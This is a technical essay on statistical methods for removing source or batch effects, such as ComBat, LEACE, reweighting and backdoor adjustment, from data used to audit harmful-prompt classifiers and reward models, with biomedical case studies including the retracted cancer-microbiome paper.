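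Researchers were still using RewardBench 2 in mid-2026, sometimes for both development and testing. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which develops written guidance for language models acting as judges, used 100 cases from each of the benchmark's five parts to improve the guidance and tested it on the other 1,263. The two sets contain different cases but share the same collections, generating models and labelling rules. Some of any gain on the 1,263 cases could therefore come from fitting the guidance to how RewardBench 2 was made. A fairer test would hold out one entire part.

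## Correcting for source differences

An auditor who finds a source effect can adjust the data so that the sources look alike, or leave the data unchanged and add a term for source to the analysis. In the unbalanced table above, being harmful adds 2 points to a prompt's score and coming from file A adds 3. Subtracting 3 from every file A score and comparing the harmful and harmless averages gives the correct effect of harm, 2 points. A regression of the original scores on both harm and file gives the same result.

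The regression estimates both effects together, so its margin of error for harm reflects how hard it was to separate harm from file. Subtracting the 3 points first treats them as known exactly, which can make later test results look more certain than they are. But adjusted data can be used with tools that can't include a source term, such as plots and nearest-neighbour searches. For an auditor with a single question, it is usually better to include source in the regression. Adjusting the data first makes more sense when many people will analyse the same data, or when a probe has to run on corrected activations.

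### How ComBat works

The best-known adjustment method is ComBat, which Johnson, Rabinovic and Li introduced in 2007 for measurements of gene activity. According to Boston University's *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data*, earlier methods often needed more than 25 samples per batch, and most studies had far fewer. Chen, Grennan and colleagues (2011) compared six programs in *Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data* and found that ComBat did best on most measures.

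Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies*, write the model for feature $g$ of example $j$ from source $i$ as

$$Y_{ijg} = \alpha_g + X_{ij}\beta_g + \gamma_{ig} + \delta_{ig}\varepsilon_{ijg}.$$

In this formula, $Y$ is the measurement, $\alpha_g$ is the feature's overall average, $X_{ij}$ contains recorded characteristics such as topic or label, and $\beta_g$ gives their effects. Source $i$ shifts the feature by $\gamma_{ig}$ and multiplies the noise $\varepsilon_{ijg}$ by $\delta_{ig}$. For text, a feature could be one dimension of an embedding.

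ComBat first fits a regression to each feature. Without its source terms, the fitted regression predicts a value $\hat m_{ijg}=\hat\alpha_g+X_{ij}\hat\beta_g$ for each example. ComBat then standardises the gap between measurement and prediction:

$$Z_{ijg} = \frac{Y_{ijg}-\hat m_{ijg}}{\hat\sigma_g},$$

where $\hat\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The average of $Z$ within source $i$, written $\hat\gamma_{ig}$, is a first estimate of the source's shift.

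An estimate from five examples is unreliable, so ComBat borrows information from the other features. It assumes that one source's shifts follow a normal distribution across features, with mean $\bar\gamma_i$ and variance $\tau_i^2$, and that its squared stretch factors follow an inverse gamma distribution with parameters $\lambda_i$ and $\theta_i$. It chooses these four numbers to match the average and spread of the first estimates. *Quantifying and correcting slide-to-slide variation in multiplexed immunofluorescence images*, which adapts ComBat to stained tissue, gives closed-form estimates of this kind. In the original version they are

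$$\gamma^*_{ig} = \frac{n_i\tau_i^2\hat\gamma_{ig}+\delta^{*2}_{ig}\bar\gamma_i}{n_i\tau_i^2+\delta^{*2}_{ig}}, \qquad \delta^{*2}_{ig} = \frac{\theta_i+\frac12\sum_j (Z_{ijg}-\gamma^*_{ig})^2}{\frac{n_i}{2}+\lambda_i-1},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of examples from the source. Each formula needs the other's result, so the software alternates between them until the values settle. The corrected value is

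$$Y^*_{ijg} = \hat m_{ijg}+\frac{\hat\sigma_g}{\delta^*_{ig}}\big(Z_{ijg}-\gamma^*_{ig}\big).$$

Suppose a source's first estimate for one feature is 1.0, its average shift across features is 0.2, $\tau_i^2$ is 0.1 and $\delta^*$ is 1. With five examples, the improved estimate is (0.5 + 0.2)/1.5 = 0.47, less than half the first estimate. With 500 examples, it is 0.98. If the feature has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and there are no recorded characteristics, the correction changes a raw value of 14 to 13.1 in the source with five examples and to 12.0 in the source with 500.

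This shrinkage relies on a batch affecting different features in similar ways, as *AutoComBat* explains. That is plausible for genes, since a weak chemical may lower many readings at once. It is harder to justify for embeddings, because the sign of each dimension is arbitrary. Reversing the sign of half the dimensions would leave all distances between texts unchanged but change the average shift $\bar\gamma_i$. But text datasets often have thousands of examples per source, so the shrinkage hardly matters and ComBat does little more than standardise each source separately.

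### What the label changes

If $X$ doesn't include the label, ComBat can remove part of the property along with the source effect. In the unbalanced table, file A's prompts average 4.8 points above the baseline and file B's average 0.2. Only 3 points of the 4.6-point gap come from the file, and the rest comes from file A having more harmful prompts. Removing the whole gap leaves harmful prompts scoring 0.72 points above harmless ones, instead of 2. With the label in $X$, the regression attributes 2 points to harm and 3 to file A, and ComBat subtracts only the 3.

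Including the label in the correction can't separate source effects from label effects when each source contains only one label. It can also introduce differences between labels that weren't in the original data.

Zhang and colleagues offer a version that corrects only the averages. They recommend it when sources differ in spread for good reasons, such as when a study combines a tightly controlled laboratory experiment with samples from patients. Prompts from a single template will also vary less than messages from real users, and increasing their spread to match would exaggerate small differences in wording.

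### Variants for scans and single cells

*ComBat‐Predict Enhances Generalizability of Neuroimaging Models to New Sites* (Xin, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reviews several versions of ComBat that brain-imaging researchers have developed for problems the original model handles badly. ComBat-GAM replaces the straight-line effect of age with a curve, and ComBatLS lets characteristics such as age affect a feature's spread as well as its average. Longitudinal ComBat handles repeated scans of the same person. CovBat also corrects correlations between features. This is relevant to probes, which combine many activations, because two sources can match on every activation separately and still differ in which activations rise together.

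*Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications* uses ComBat to correct features that neural networks extract from pathology images. Correcting text embeddings would be similar.

Harmony, a method for single-cell data, allows a batch to shift different cells by different amounts. It first reduces the data to a few dozen principal components. It then groups similar cells into clusters, letting each cell belong partly to several, with a penalty for clusters dominated by one batch. Within each cluster, it estimates how far each batch lies from the cluster's centre and moves the cells to correct for that difference. It repeats the clustering and correction until the clusters stop changing.

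The nearest equivalent for text is to cluster prompts by topic and centre each source within each cluster. Both methods assume that similar material occurs in several sources. Cell types usually recur across batches of the same tissue, but a developer may have built one prompt dataset entirely around malware and another around self-harm. A method that favours clusters containing several sources might then group unrelated topics.

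### Tests on people scanned more than once

Studies of travelling subjects provide the best evidence that these corrections work. Richter, Winzeck and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of cross-sectional and longitudinal ComBat harmonization methods*, used 161 scans of 73 healthy volunteers from four machines at two sites. Some volunteers had two scans on the same scanner, and others had scans on different scanners. Ordinary noise affected both groups, so the extra variation in the second group measured the scanner effect.

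Diffusion scans, which measure how water moves through tissue, showed clear scanner effects. Three versions of ComBat removed nearly all of these effects, but part of the effect in one region of white matter remained. Richter and colleagues also measured how people's brains changed over several years. Before correction, changes measured on different scanners mostly disagreed with those measured on one scanner. After correction, they agreed much better.

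In one study, scans of brain structure showed no detectable scanner effect, probably because every machine came from the same manufacturer and used the same settings. Correcting the scans anyway obscured some of the real change over time. An auditor can adapt the study's design by having each annotator pool rate some responses twice. If ratings differ no more between two pools than between each pool's own two rounds, there is little to correct.

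Shou, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Brain structure characteristics in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, scanned the same 14 adults on each of four machines. Before correction, 40 of 82 brain regions differed between machines, and after ComBat none did. Average reliability, the share of variation that reflects real differences between people, rose from 0.597 to 0.683. A correction based on comparing each person's scans across machines did about as well, at 0.681. The researchers fitted and tested both corrections on the same 14 people, so these results may overstate the improvement.

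The two methods differed more when Shou and colleagues applied them to 294 children. ComBat reduced the estimated scanner differences from 0.056 to 0.031, but it also reduced the differences between groups of typically developing children at different sites from 0.038 to 0.025. The travellers' correction removed less of the scanner effect, leaving 0.048, and barely changed the differences between the children. Yamashita and colleagues had described this weakness of ComBat, which can't separate differences between scanners from unrecorded differences between the people scanned.

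### Removing source from embeddings

The simplest counterpart of ComBat for language models is centring. The auditor subtracts each source's average embedding from its examples and adds back the overall average. This is ComBat's correction for averages without recorded characteristics or shrinkage. It is also a special case of linear concept erasure, a family of methods that remove information about a chosen attribute from embeddings. Let $s$ be a list of zeros and a single one marking an example's source. If the source is known, the smallest change to the embeddings that makes them uncorrelated with source, as *LEACE* (2023) proves, is

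$$x' = x - \Sigma_{XS}\Sigma_{SS}^{+}\big(s-E[S]\big).$$

Here $\Sigma_{XS}$ is the covariance between the embeddings and the source indicators, $\Sigma_{SS}$ is the covariance of the source indicators, and the plus sign denotes a generalised inverse. The formula subtracts what a regression on source would predict, apart from a constant. When each source has its own indicator, this amounts to centring the embeddings within each source.

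Standard LEACE doesn't need to know the source of a new example. With $\mu$ as the average embedding and $\Sigma$ as the covariance of the embeddings, it computes

$$r(x) = x-\Sigma^{1/2}P\,(\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}(x-\mu).$$

The rightmost factors rescale the embeddings so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. $P$ then keeps only the directions along which the source averages differ. With two sources, there is at most one such direction. $\Sigma^{1/2}$ returns the result to the original scale so that it can be subtracted from the embedding. After the subtraction, no linear classifier can predict the source with a lower expected loss than one that ignores the embedding.

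That guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, which can still use differences in spread or in combinations of features. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even a linear score may rank examples by source better than chance, because the AUC depends on more than the averages. It also distinguishes erasing an attribute overall from erasing it within each label. In the unbalanced table, both files average zero after centring, but harmful prompts average 0.2 in file A and 1.8 in file B. A source classifier restricted to harmful prompts can still tell the files apart, so an auditor should repeat that test after any correction.

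SPLINCE, a related method, removes linear information about source while preserving the covariance between embeddings and label, which is similar to including the label in ComBat. It can't both remove the source information and preserve this covariance in a fully separated design, because the direction that separates the files also separates harmful from harmless.

*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applies linear concept erasure to document embeddings so that documents from different sources can be matched by content. This setting is easier than a safety audit if the sources cover many of the same subjects. Centring also assumes, like ComBat, that a source shifts every example equally, which is often false for text. Wrapping a malware request in a page of role-play may change its embedding differently from wrapping a recipe request, and one average shift would then correct both badly.

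### Training source out of reward models

Domain-adversarial training teaches a network to represent data so that their source is hidden. While the network learns its main task, a second part learns to predict the source from the representation, and the network learns to make that prediction harder. Xin and colleagues mention imaging methods that similarly "unlearn" the scanner.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, used this approach to transfer a reward model from data with preference labels to new data without them. They added two outputs to Google's Gemma 2B model, one that scores responses and a "critic" that separates the labelled data from the new data. The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance points must move to turn one distribution into the other, and the language model learns to reduce it.

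| Labelled data | New data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English answers from Reddit | Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Formal rewrites of Reddit posts | The original posts | 67.1% | 70.3% |
| Ten safety examples | The rest of the safety dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Fragments of student essays | Whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 |

The first three rows show accuracy, and the last shows the rank correlation with human scores. The gain on essays is weak evidence that the adversarial part helps, because a simpler method reached 0.562 and a reward model trained on labelled essays reached 0.855.

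Wu and Choudhury prove that the error on the new data is at most the error on the labelled data plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the two. They assume that one true reward function applies to both, which is reasonable for a translated answer but not for two annotator pools that want different things.

Adversarial training also tends to rely on the property being equally common in each source. Suppose training produced a representation in which file A's prompts, harmful and harmless together, were indistinguishable from file B's. Any classifier using that representation would flag the same share of both files. But 90% of file A is harmful and only 10% of file B, so the classifier's average error across the two files would be at least 40%. Preference pairs mostly avoid this problem, because each contains one preferred and one rejected response. For harm labels, the auditor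 can align the sources separately within each label if both sources contain each label.

A reward model can learn the wrong rule even when the data from two sources is perfectly aligned. Wu and Choudhury give the example of a model that should pick the odd one out. Each labelled set is fruit with one vegetable, and each new set is vegetables with one fruit. The model could make the two collections look alike while learning to reward anything that isn't a fruit, which works on the labelled sets and fails on the new ones. Wu and Choudhury suggest more varied new data as a remedy. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's adversarial reward model had a similar limit, since it helped only when the training data included some mismatched examples.

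*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compresses each prompt and response into two sets of variables and makes one set independent of a recorded nuisance, such as whether the response flatters the user. A reward model then learns from that set alone. In one experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right" predicted the preferred response less reliably in the test data than in the training data. The method's worst-case accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. In a second experiment, where a product review's subject predicted its sentiment, the worst-case accuracies were 60% and 31%.

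These are large improvements, but 63% is still poor on a task where guessing gets about 50%. Independence is also a strict requirement. If one language model writes better answers, a reward model that must ignore everything related to authorship will lose some information about quality.

Ng and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, several annotators can replace the recorded nuisance. The method then keeps only the variables that every annotator's judgements depend on, so it would keep any bias that all the annotators share and drop values held by only some of them. In their experiments, Ng and colleagues test only the version with a recorded nuisance.

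### Reweighting and matching

Reweighting leaves every feature unchanged and changes how much each example counts in training. To break the link between source and label, a developer can give an example with label $y$ from source $s$ the weight

$$w(s,y)=\frac{P(Y=y)}{P(Y=y\mid S=s)}.$$

In the unbalanced table, each of file A's 90 harmful prompts gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and each of its 10 harmless prompts gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. Each group then counts as 50 prompts. Weighting makes the result less precise, because a few heavily weighted examples determine much of it. By the usual formula, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the 200 weighted prompts carry about as much information as 72 equally weighted ones. Weighting can't correct a fully separated design, because some combinations of file and label have no examples.

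Biomedical researchers use the same idea to make two groups of patients comparable in age or sex. Bridgeford and colleagues compared weighting and matching with ordinary ComBat in simulations. Every method removed the batch effect when the recorded characteristic had a straight-line effect on the measurement, even if the batches overlapped little in that characteristic. When the effect was curved, ordinary ComBat worked only with almost complete overlap. With very little overlap, it left a difference about as large as the original or larger, while matching and a method that combined weighting with regression removed nearly all of it.

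Matching and reweighting both assume ignorability, which is harder to defend for prompts than for patients. Two files balanced on label and topic may still differ greatly in tone, intent and detail.

### Backdoor adjustment

Backdoor adjustment puts source in the model but doesn't require the source of a new input. The classifier learns the probability of harm from the text and the source together. For a new prompt, it calculates that probability as if the prompt had come from each training source in turn, then averages the answers:

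$$P_{\text{adj}}(y\mid x)=\sum_s P(y\mid x,s)\,P(s).$$

In the earlier example of numbered lines, where 90% of file A and 10% of file B are harmful, a classifier that uses only the numbering estimates the probability of harm as 0.86. If the files are equally large, backdoor adjustment gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for any prompt, numbered or not, so the formatting no longer affects the estimate. On a platform where 1% of prompts are harmful, the correct probability is 0.01, so the developer also has to correct for the change in the overall rate.

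*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on 4,405 clinical notes from pain patients at the University of Washington and intensive-care patients in the public MIMIC-III dataset. The task was to detect drug abuse, which annotators had found in 41.1% of the Washington notes and 19.8% of the MIMIC ones. The researchers used a logistic regression on the words of each note plus an indicator of its source. Multiplying the indicator by 10 made it easier for the regression to attribute a difference to the source instead of to words typical of that source.

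They drew training sets in which 50% of Washington notes and 20% of MIMIC notes were positive, and test sets with many other combinations of these percentages. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a classifier finds most positive notes with few false alarms. As the share of positives from MIMIC rose, the ordinary classifier got worse, and the adjusted one eventually scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher. The difference reached 0.04 to 0.06 when Sentence-BERT embeddings replaced word indicators.

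The adjusted classifier performs more steadily when the link between source and label weakens or reverses, but slightly worse when the link strengthens. When the Washington notes had an even larger share of the positives than in training, the ordinary classifier did better by 0.01 to 0.02, as expected, because a stronger link makes the shortcut more useful. A developer who expects the link to persist might prefer the ordinary classifier, but an auditor who wants to know whether a classifier recognises drug abuse should not count the shortcut in its favour.

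A follow-up paper, *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), measured how steeply performance changed as the link between source and label changed. In one setting with Sentence-BERT, adjustment reduced the slope from 0.035 to 0.005, where zero would mean no change. Embeddings from Meta's Llama 2 were less sensitive before adjustment and gained less from it. Results were similar for hate speech, using one dataset of modified examples and one of posts from a white supremacist forum. The hate speech test is the closest of these to a safety classifier, although each source contained both hateful and harmless text.

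Backdoor adjustment also needs overlap between the sources, because it estimates the probability of harm for each kind of text in each source. Two hospitals may both treat people of every age, but writing styles often differ so much between sources that file B contains almost nothing written in file A's style. The regression then has to extrapolate, on the assumption that words have the same effect in both files.

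### New sources and missing labels

Correction methods differ in the information they need, so one that works on a fixed collection of examples may be impossible to apply to a new prompt.

| Method | Needed to fit the correction | Needed for a new input |
|---|---|---|
| ComBat, with the label included | Source and label | Source and label |
| ComBat for averages only, with the label included | Source and label | Source |
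| Centring by source | Source | Source |
| LEACE | Source | Neither |
| Adversarial training | Source, and labels for some examples | Neither |
| Reweighting | Source and label | Neither |
| Backdoor adjustment | Source and label | Neither |

A classifier can't use a correction that requires the label it is meant to predict. The version of ComBat that corrects only averages avoids this problem for sources in the data used to fit it. With the scale correction $\delta^*$ set to 1, the terms involving the label cancel, leaving $Y^*=Y-\hat\sigma_g\gamma^*_{ig}$. The auditor therefore needs labels only to estimate the shift $\hat\sigma_g\gamma^*_{ig}$, and can subtract it from unlabeled examples.

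A new source has no estimated shift to subtract, and refitting ComBat to include it changes the corrected values of all the old examples. A classifier trained on the old values may then no longer fit. Zhang and colleagues solve this by keeping one batch fixed as a reference and adjusting every other batch to match it. Software such as combatlearn fits the correction on training data only and reuses it on test data, which also prevents leakage between the two. However, the fitted correction covers only sources that were in the training data.

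Xin and colleagues' method, ComBat-Predict, keeps the averages and effects from the original sites and estimates only the shift and stretch at a new site. They left out each of 64 imaging sites in turn, with 3 to 20 people per site. At all but two sites, the typical difference in cortical thickness from an ordinary ComBat fit that included the site was below 0.1 mm. In another test, they compared patients at 30 new sites with a reference group of 12,396 healthy people. Correcting the new sites raised the AUC for detecting Alzheimer's disease from 0.77 to 0.85.

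The second test required at least three people known to be healthy at each new site, because the researchers used them to estimate the site's shift. A developer could similarly collect a few dozen known harmless prompts from a new platform and measure how much their activations differ from those of harmless training prompts. This assumes that the platform shifts the activations of harmful prompts by the same amount.

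LEACE and backdoor adjustment can be applied to prompts from any source, but they correct only for differences among the training sources. A new platform's style may lie in a direction that LEACE did not remove, which may partly explain why none of the seven fixes Fomin tried closed the gap on held-out datasets. Attackers' styles are even harder to correct for, because each attacker can write differently and nobody has a set of their harmless prompts to measure their style from.

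## How correction can create false signal

A correction subtracts an estimate of each source's effect, and the estimate always contains some error. In the unbalanced table, coming from file A adds 3 points to a prompt's score. Suppose an auditor sets the correction to preserve the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and the correction estimates the file effect as 2.5 points. Every prompt from file A still scores half a point too high. File A contains 90 of the 100 harmful prompts but only 10 of the 100 harmless ones, so the error adds 0.45 points to the harmful average and 0.05 to the harmless one. Harm then appears to add 2.4 points instead of 2.

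A regression that includes the file allows for this uncertainty, but a later test on the corrected scores doesn't. The test treats the 200 scores as independent, although all the scores from file A share one error, so its margin of error is too narrow.

### Effective and nominal sample size

Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, worked out how much too narrow. Let source $i$ contain $n_{i1}$ harmful and $n_{i0}$ harmless examples, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise. The difference between the two averages inside that source has variance $\sigma^2/\nu_i$, where

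$$\nu_i=\frac{1}{1/n_{i1}+1/n_{i0}}.$$

The best overall estimate weights each source by $\nu_i$ and has variance $\sigma^2/\nu$, with $\nu=\sum_i\nu_i$. A test that ignores source sees only the totals, $n_1$ and $n_0$, and assumes a variance of $\sigma^2/\nu_0$, with

$$\nu_0=\frac{1}{1/n_1+1/n_0}.$$

Nygaard and colleagues call $\nu$ the effective sample size and $\nu_0$ the nominal one. The two are equal only if every source has the same proportion of harmful examples. Otherwise $\nu$ is smaller.

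One of their designs has two batches of six samples, with the two groups split 1:5 in one batch and 5:1 in the other. Each batch gives $\nu_i = 1/(1/1+1/5) = 0.83$, so $\nu$ is 1.67. Each group has six samples in total, so $\nu_0$ is 3. The ratio is 0.56, so the later test understates the variance by a factor of 1.8. A test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% will have an actual rate of about 14%. The relative increase is larger at stricter thresholds, and at 0.001 false positives are about 14 times as common as they should be.

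More data doesn't help. With 1,200 samples in the same proportions, $\nu$ is 167 and $\nu_0$ is 300, and the ratio is still 0.56. The true margin of error shrinks, but the reported one shrinks just as fast. Nygaard and colleagues confirmed this with random numbers for 20,000 genes, adding a batch effect to a tenth of them. Small p-values were too common with 12, 120 and 1,200 samples alike. (If there are no batch effects at all, ComBat's shrinkage does reduce the problem as the sample grows.)

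For the unbalanced table of prompts, $\nu$ is 18 and $\nu_0$ is 50. If an auditor corrected 4,096 activations and tested each for an association with harm, about 24% of those unrelated to harm would appear significant at the 5% level. A source with only one label adds to $\nu_0$ but not to $\nu$, which is a problem for benchmarks like Fomin's, where most datasets have one label. In a fully separated design, the effective sample size is zero.

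### A disputed comparison of two drugs

In 2014, Towfic and others compared how Copaxone, a multiple sclerosis drug, and a generic version of it affect gene activity. The 34 samples treated with Copaxone and 11 treated with the generic were spread over 17 measuring chips, along with samples from other treatments. Several chips held samples from only one of the two drugs. The researchers used ComBat to correct for differences between chips while preserving differences between treatments, and found hundreds of differences between the two drugs' effects.

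Nygaard and colleagues repeated the analysis and found 2,011 genes that differed between the drugs. They used a false discovery rate of 5%, which is meant to keep false findings to about one in twenty of those reported. When they left the data uncorrected and included chip as a variable in the statistical model, they found 11.

In *Letter to the Editor response*, Towfic, Kusko and Zeskind (2016) agreed that correction can overstate significance but defended their finding. Each sample had been measured on two physical strips, and Nygaard and colleagues had used one averaged value per sample. Towfic and colleagues kept the strips separate, added a term for the correlation between them, and found 1,474 differences using the same model with chip included. They found 1,749 and 1,968 using two other models that allowed for repeated measurements.

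The reply shows that the count of 11 depends on how the analyst handles the strips, but it is less convincing as evidence that the drugs differ. Each sample received one drug, so a second strip measures the same sample again and adds no information about how samples vary. Averaging the strips should therefore lose little information about the drugs, and the rise from 11 to 1,474 suggests that the models may have partly counted strips as extra samples. Running the models on random numbers with the same layout would have been a good way to check, but the reply reports no such test.

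Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), including ComBat co-creator W. Evan Johnson, reanalyzed these data in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation*. They calculated the correlations that correction introduces between samples and accounted for them in the later test. The number of significant genes fell from 1,928 to zero, though they acknowledge that other models do find differences.

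They also simulated a bladder-cancer study in which three of the five batches contained only cancer or only control samples. The study's effective sample size is 6.3 and its nominal sample size is 11.9, so the formula predicts a false-positive rate of about 16%. When the batches differed in average but not in spread, ComBat's rate was 14.6% to 15.5%, close to this prediction.

Including batch as a variable in the regression kept the false positive rate near 5% unless the batches also differed greatly in spread. In that case the rate rose to about 8%, while ComBat's fell to 3.5% or less, because ComBat adjusts for differences in spread and an ordinary regression doesn't. An auditor who includes source in a regression should therefore let the noise variance differ between sources.

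### Significant results from random numbers

Zindler, Frieling and colleagues (2020, *Simulating ComBat*) became suspicious of their own results after a standard software package found many differences in DNA methylation between two groups of patients. DNA methylation consists of chemical tags on DNA, which current chips measure at more than 700,000 sites. To test the package, the researchers gave it random numbers with realistic averages and spreads, so any difference it found had to be false.

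One study simulated 48 samples on six chips and corrected for each sample's chip and row. The package it used automatically passes each sample's group to ComBat. This produced an average of 109,097 significant sites when the groups were unevenly distributed over the chips, compared with 5,597 when they were distributed randomly and 3,160 when they were balanced. Calling ComBat directly, without the group labels, nearly eliminated the false positives, but in unbalanced data this can also remove real differences.

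The balanced result is surprising, since Nygaard and colleagues' formula predicts no inflation there. The inflation probably arises partly because the correction estimates many numbers from little data. Eight rows and six chips require 12 estimates per site, in addition to the group averages. Fitting them removes some of the ordinary noise, so a later test that doesn't adjust for this underestimates the noise variance by a factor of about 46/34, or 1.35. An auditor who corrects for dataset, template, annotator pool and month together could have the same problem even with a perfectly balanced design.

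Larger samples reduced false positives in the balanced design but increased them in the unbalanced one. With 768 samples, a balanced run gave no false positives, while the unbalanced design gave 517,941 false sites. Zindler and colleagues added chips as they added samples, so the increase doesn't contradict the argument that the ratio stays constant when the proportions do. It would make sense if most of the extra chips held only one group.

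They then copied the layouts of published studies that had reported suspicious results after using ComBat. One such study had found 9,612 significant sites in one comparison and 19,214 in another. Random numbers in the same layout, also corrected with ComBat, produced averages of 11,271 and 23,477, so the layout and the correction could account for the whole finding.

ComBat doesn't always perform this badly. In simulations for *ComBat-met*, a newer method for methylation data, applying ordinary ComBat to transformed values and including batch in the model each kept false positives close to 5% in most cases. Zindler and colleagues also found that most versions of ComBat made real differences easier to detect. But an auditor needs to know how the correction behaves with one particular arrangement of sources and labels, and papers seldom give enough detail to determine this. Of the 54 papers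 that Zindler and colleagues checked, none described its batches and correction fully enough for them to recreate the analysis.

### The cancer microbiome

In 2020, Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that nearly every type of cancer has its own mixture of microbes. They had searched for microbial DNA in 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, covering 33 types of cancer. Most of their classifiers identified a cancer from its microbes with 95% to 100% accuracy. According to Retraction Watch, the paper had 610 citations and was key to the founding of the company Micronoma.

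Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, reanalysed the data and found two separate errors, one of which came before any correction. Poore and colleagues had discarded the DNA fragments that matched a human reference genome and compared the rest with a database of microbes. But millions of human fragments had passed through the filter, and some of the microbial genomes in the database mistakenly contained stretches of human DNA, so the analysis counted human fragments as bacteria. In one bladder tumour, the original analysis found 327,985 *Streptococcus* fragments and the reanalysis found one.

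The other error arose when Poore and colleagues normalised the counts to remove batch effects. *Hepandensovirus*, which infects crustaceans, had a raw count of zero in all 79 samples of a rare adrenal cancer. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 had the value 3.078874655. Only 77 samples in the rest of the dataset had a value that low or lower. A classifier could therefore use the normalised value to identify 90% of the adrenal cancers with very few false alarms, even though the virus was not detected in any of them.

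Gihawi and colleagues selected samples and microbes for which every raw count was zero, then ran the original code on the normalised values for those entries. Across 32 types of cancer, the median classifier detected 94% of cases and correctly rejected 90% of the other samples. Fourteen of the 32 classifiers did at least as well as the published versions.

It isn't clear which step went wrong, but *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* (Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer, 2023) points to a possible cause. The laboratory that sequenced a sample was closely linked to the type of cancer, and the normalisation adjusted for laboratory. Adjusting a column of zeros this way can give samples from different laboratories different values, which then also indicate the type of cancer. The resulting differences were tiny, around 0.006 for the adrenal cancer, but a classifier that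 splits on thresholds can use a difference of any size.

#### The defence and the retraction

Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024) replied for the original team in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They pointed out that the normalisation had never used cancer type as an input. They also trained classifiers separately on each sequencing centre's data, once with raw counts and once with normalised counts. Both versions performed about equally well and relied on similar microbes, and both performed much worse when the labels were shuffled.

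Comparing raw and corrected data within one source is a good check, and it gives some evidence that the raw counts distinguished cancers. But it could easily miss the suspected error. If the normalisation added a laboratory-specific pattern to the data, all samples from one laboratory would share that pattern, so it couldn't help a classifier that sees only that laboratory. The shuffling test has a similar weakness because the team appears to have shuffled labels on data that were already normalised. This breaks the labels' link to any artefact as well as to any real signal.

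Sepich-Poore and colleagues found human DNA contamination in only about 1% of the microbial genomes, and removing the affected microbes hardly changed the results. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, explain why a small percentage can still matter. The contamination often consists of sequences that occur many times in human DNA, so tens of thousands of fragments can match a single contaminating sequence.

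*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024. The notice said that expert review had found that some conclusions were no longer supported, and all the authors agreed to the retraction.

Argument about the zeros continued. Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, were both co-authors of the 2024 defence. They showed that a legitimate transformation can also turn zeros into useful values. The centred log-ratio adds a tiny constant $c$ to every abundance in a sample and divides by the sample's geometric mean, $g$, before taking logarithms. A microbe with zero abundance then gets

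$$\log c-\log g,$$

which depends only on the sample's other microbes. If those differ between cancers, so will this value, although the transformation never uses a label or another sample. The effect appeared in three of the four microbes that Gihawi and colleagues had highlighted, including the crustacean virus.

In *Reply to Austin and Korem*, Salzberg (2025) accepted the theory but called it a straw man, because the original criticism rested on much more than the zeros. Austin and Korem say that their work doesn't validate the retracted paper. Their explanation also fits the adrenal cancers poorly. A summary of each sample's other microbes should vary between samples, but 71 samples shared the same value to nine decimal places. An adjustment applied to a whole group of samples would more naturally produce that pattern.

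Later work has mostly gone against the original finding. Ge and colleagues examined 5,734 genomes from 25 types of cancer and found that half of the earlier counts they compared were at least 56 times too high. They detected known links, such as papillomavirus in cervical tumours, but found no evidence of a microbial community in any of the cancers. The study appeared in a journal in September 2025, according to ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study, scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome*. In *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer*, Gihawi, Wood and Clark (2025) studied 8,908 other patients with 22 types of cancer and found clearly distinct microbes only in colorectal tumours.

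### Leakage between training and test data

A correction can also pass information from the test data to the classifier. This happens most obviously when a researcher corrects the whole dataset before splitting it, because the test examples then help determine the correction. If the correction uses the labels, the test labels help determine it too.

With ComBat, the label can even enter the corrected values directly. ComBat rescales each example's distance from a prediction that depends on its label. If a source's noise is $\delta$ times the usual size, and the fitted effect of harm on a feature is $\hat\beta$, then being labelled harmful adds

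$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)\hat\beta$$

to the corrected value, whatever the text says. With $\delta=1.25$ and $\hat\beta=2$, that is 0.4. Even for a feature unrelated to harm, $\hat\beta$ won't be exactly zero, and a classifier can add up small traces from thousands of features.

*Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2024) measured leakage when predicting people's ages from brain scans in several datasets. In one experiment, each dataset covered a different age range, so a scan's dataset indicated the person's approximate age. In another, all the datasets covered the same ages. The table shows the average error in years.

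| Correction | Test ages used | Site and age linked | Site and age not linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Fitted before splitting | Yes | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Fitted on training data, preserving age | Yes | 4.3 | 6.2 |
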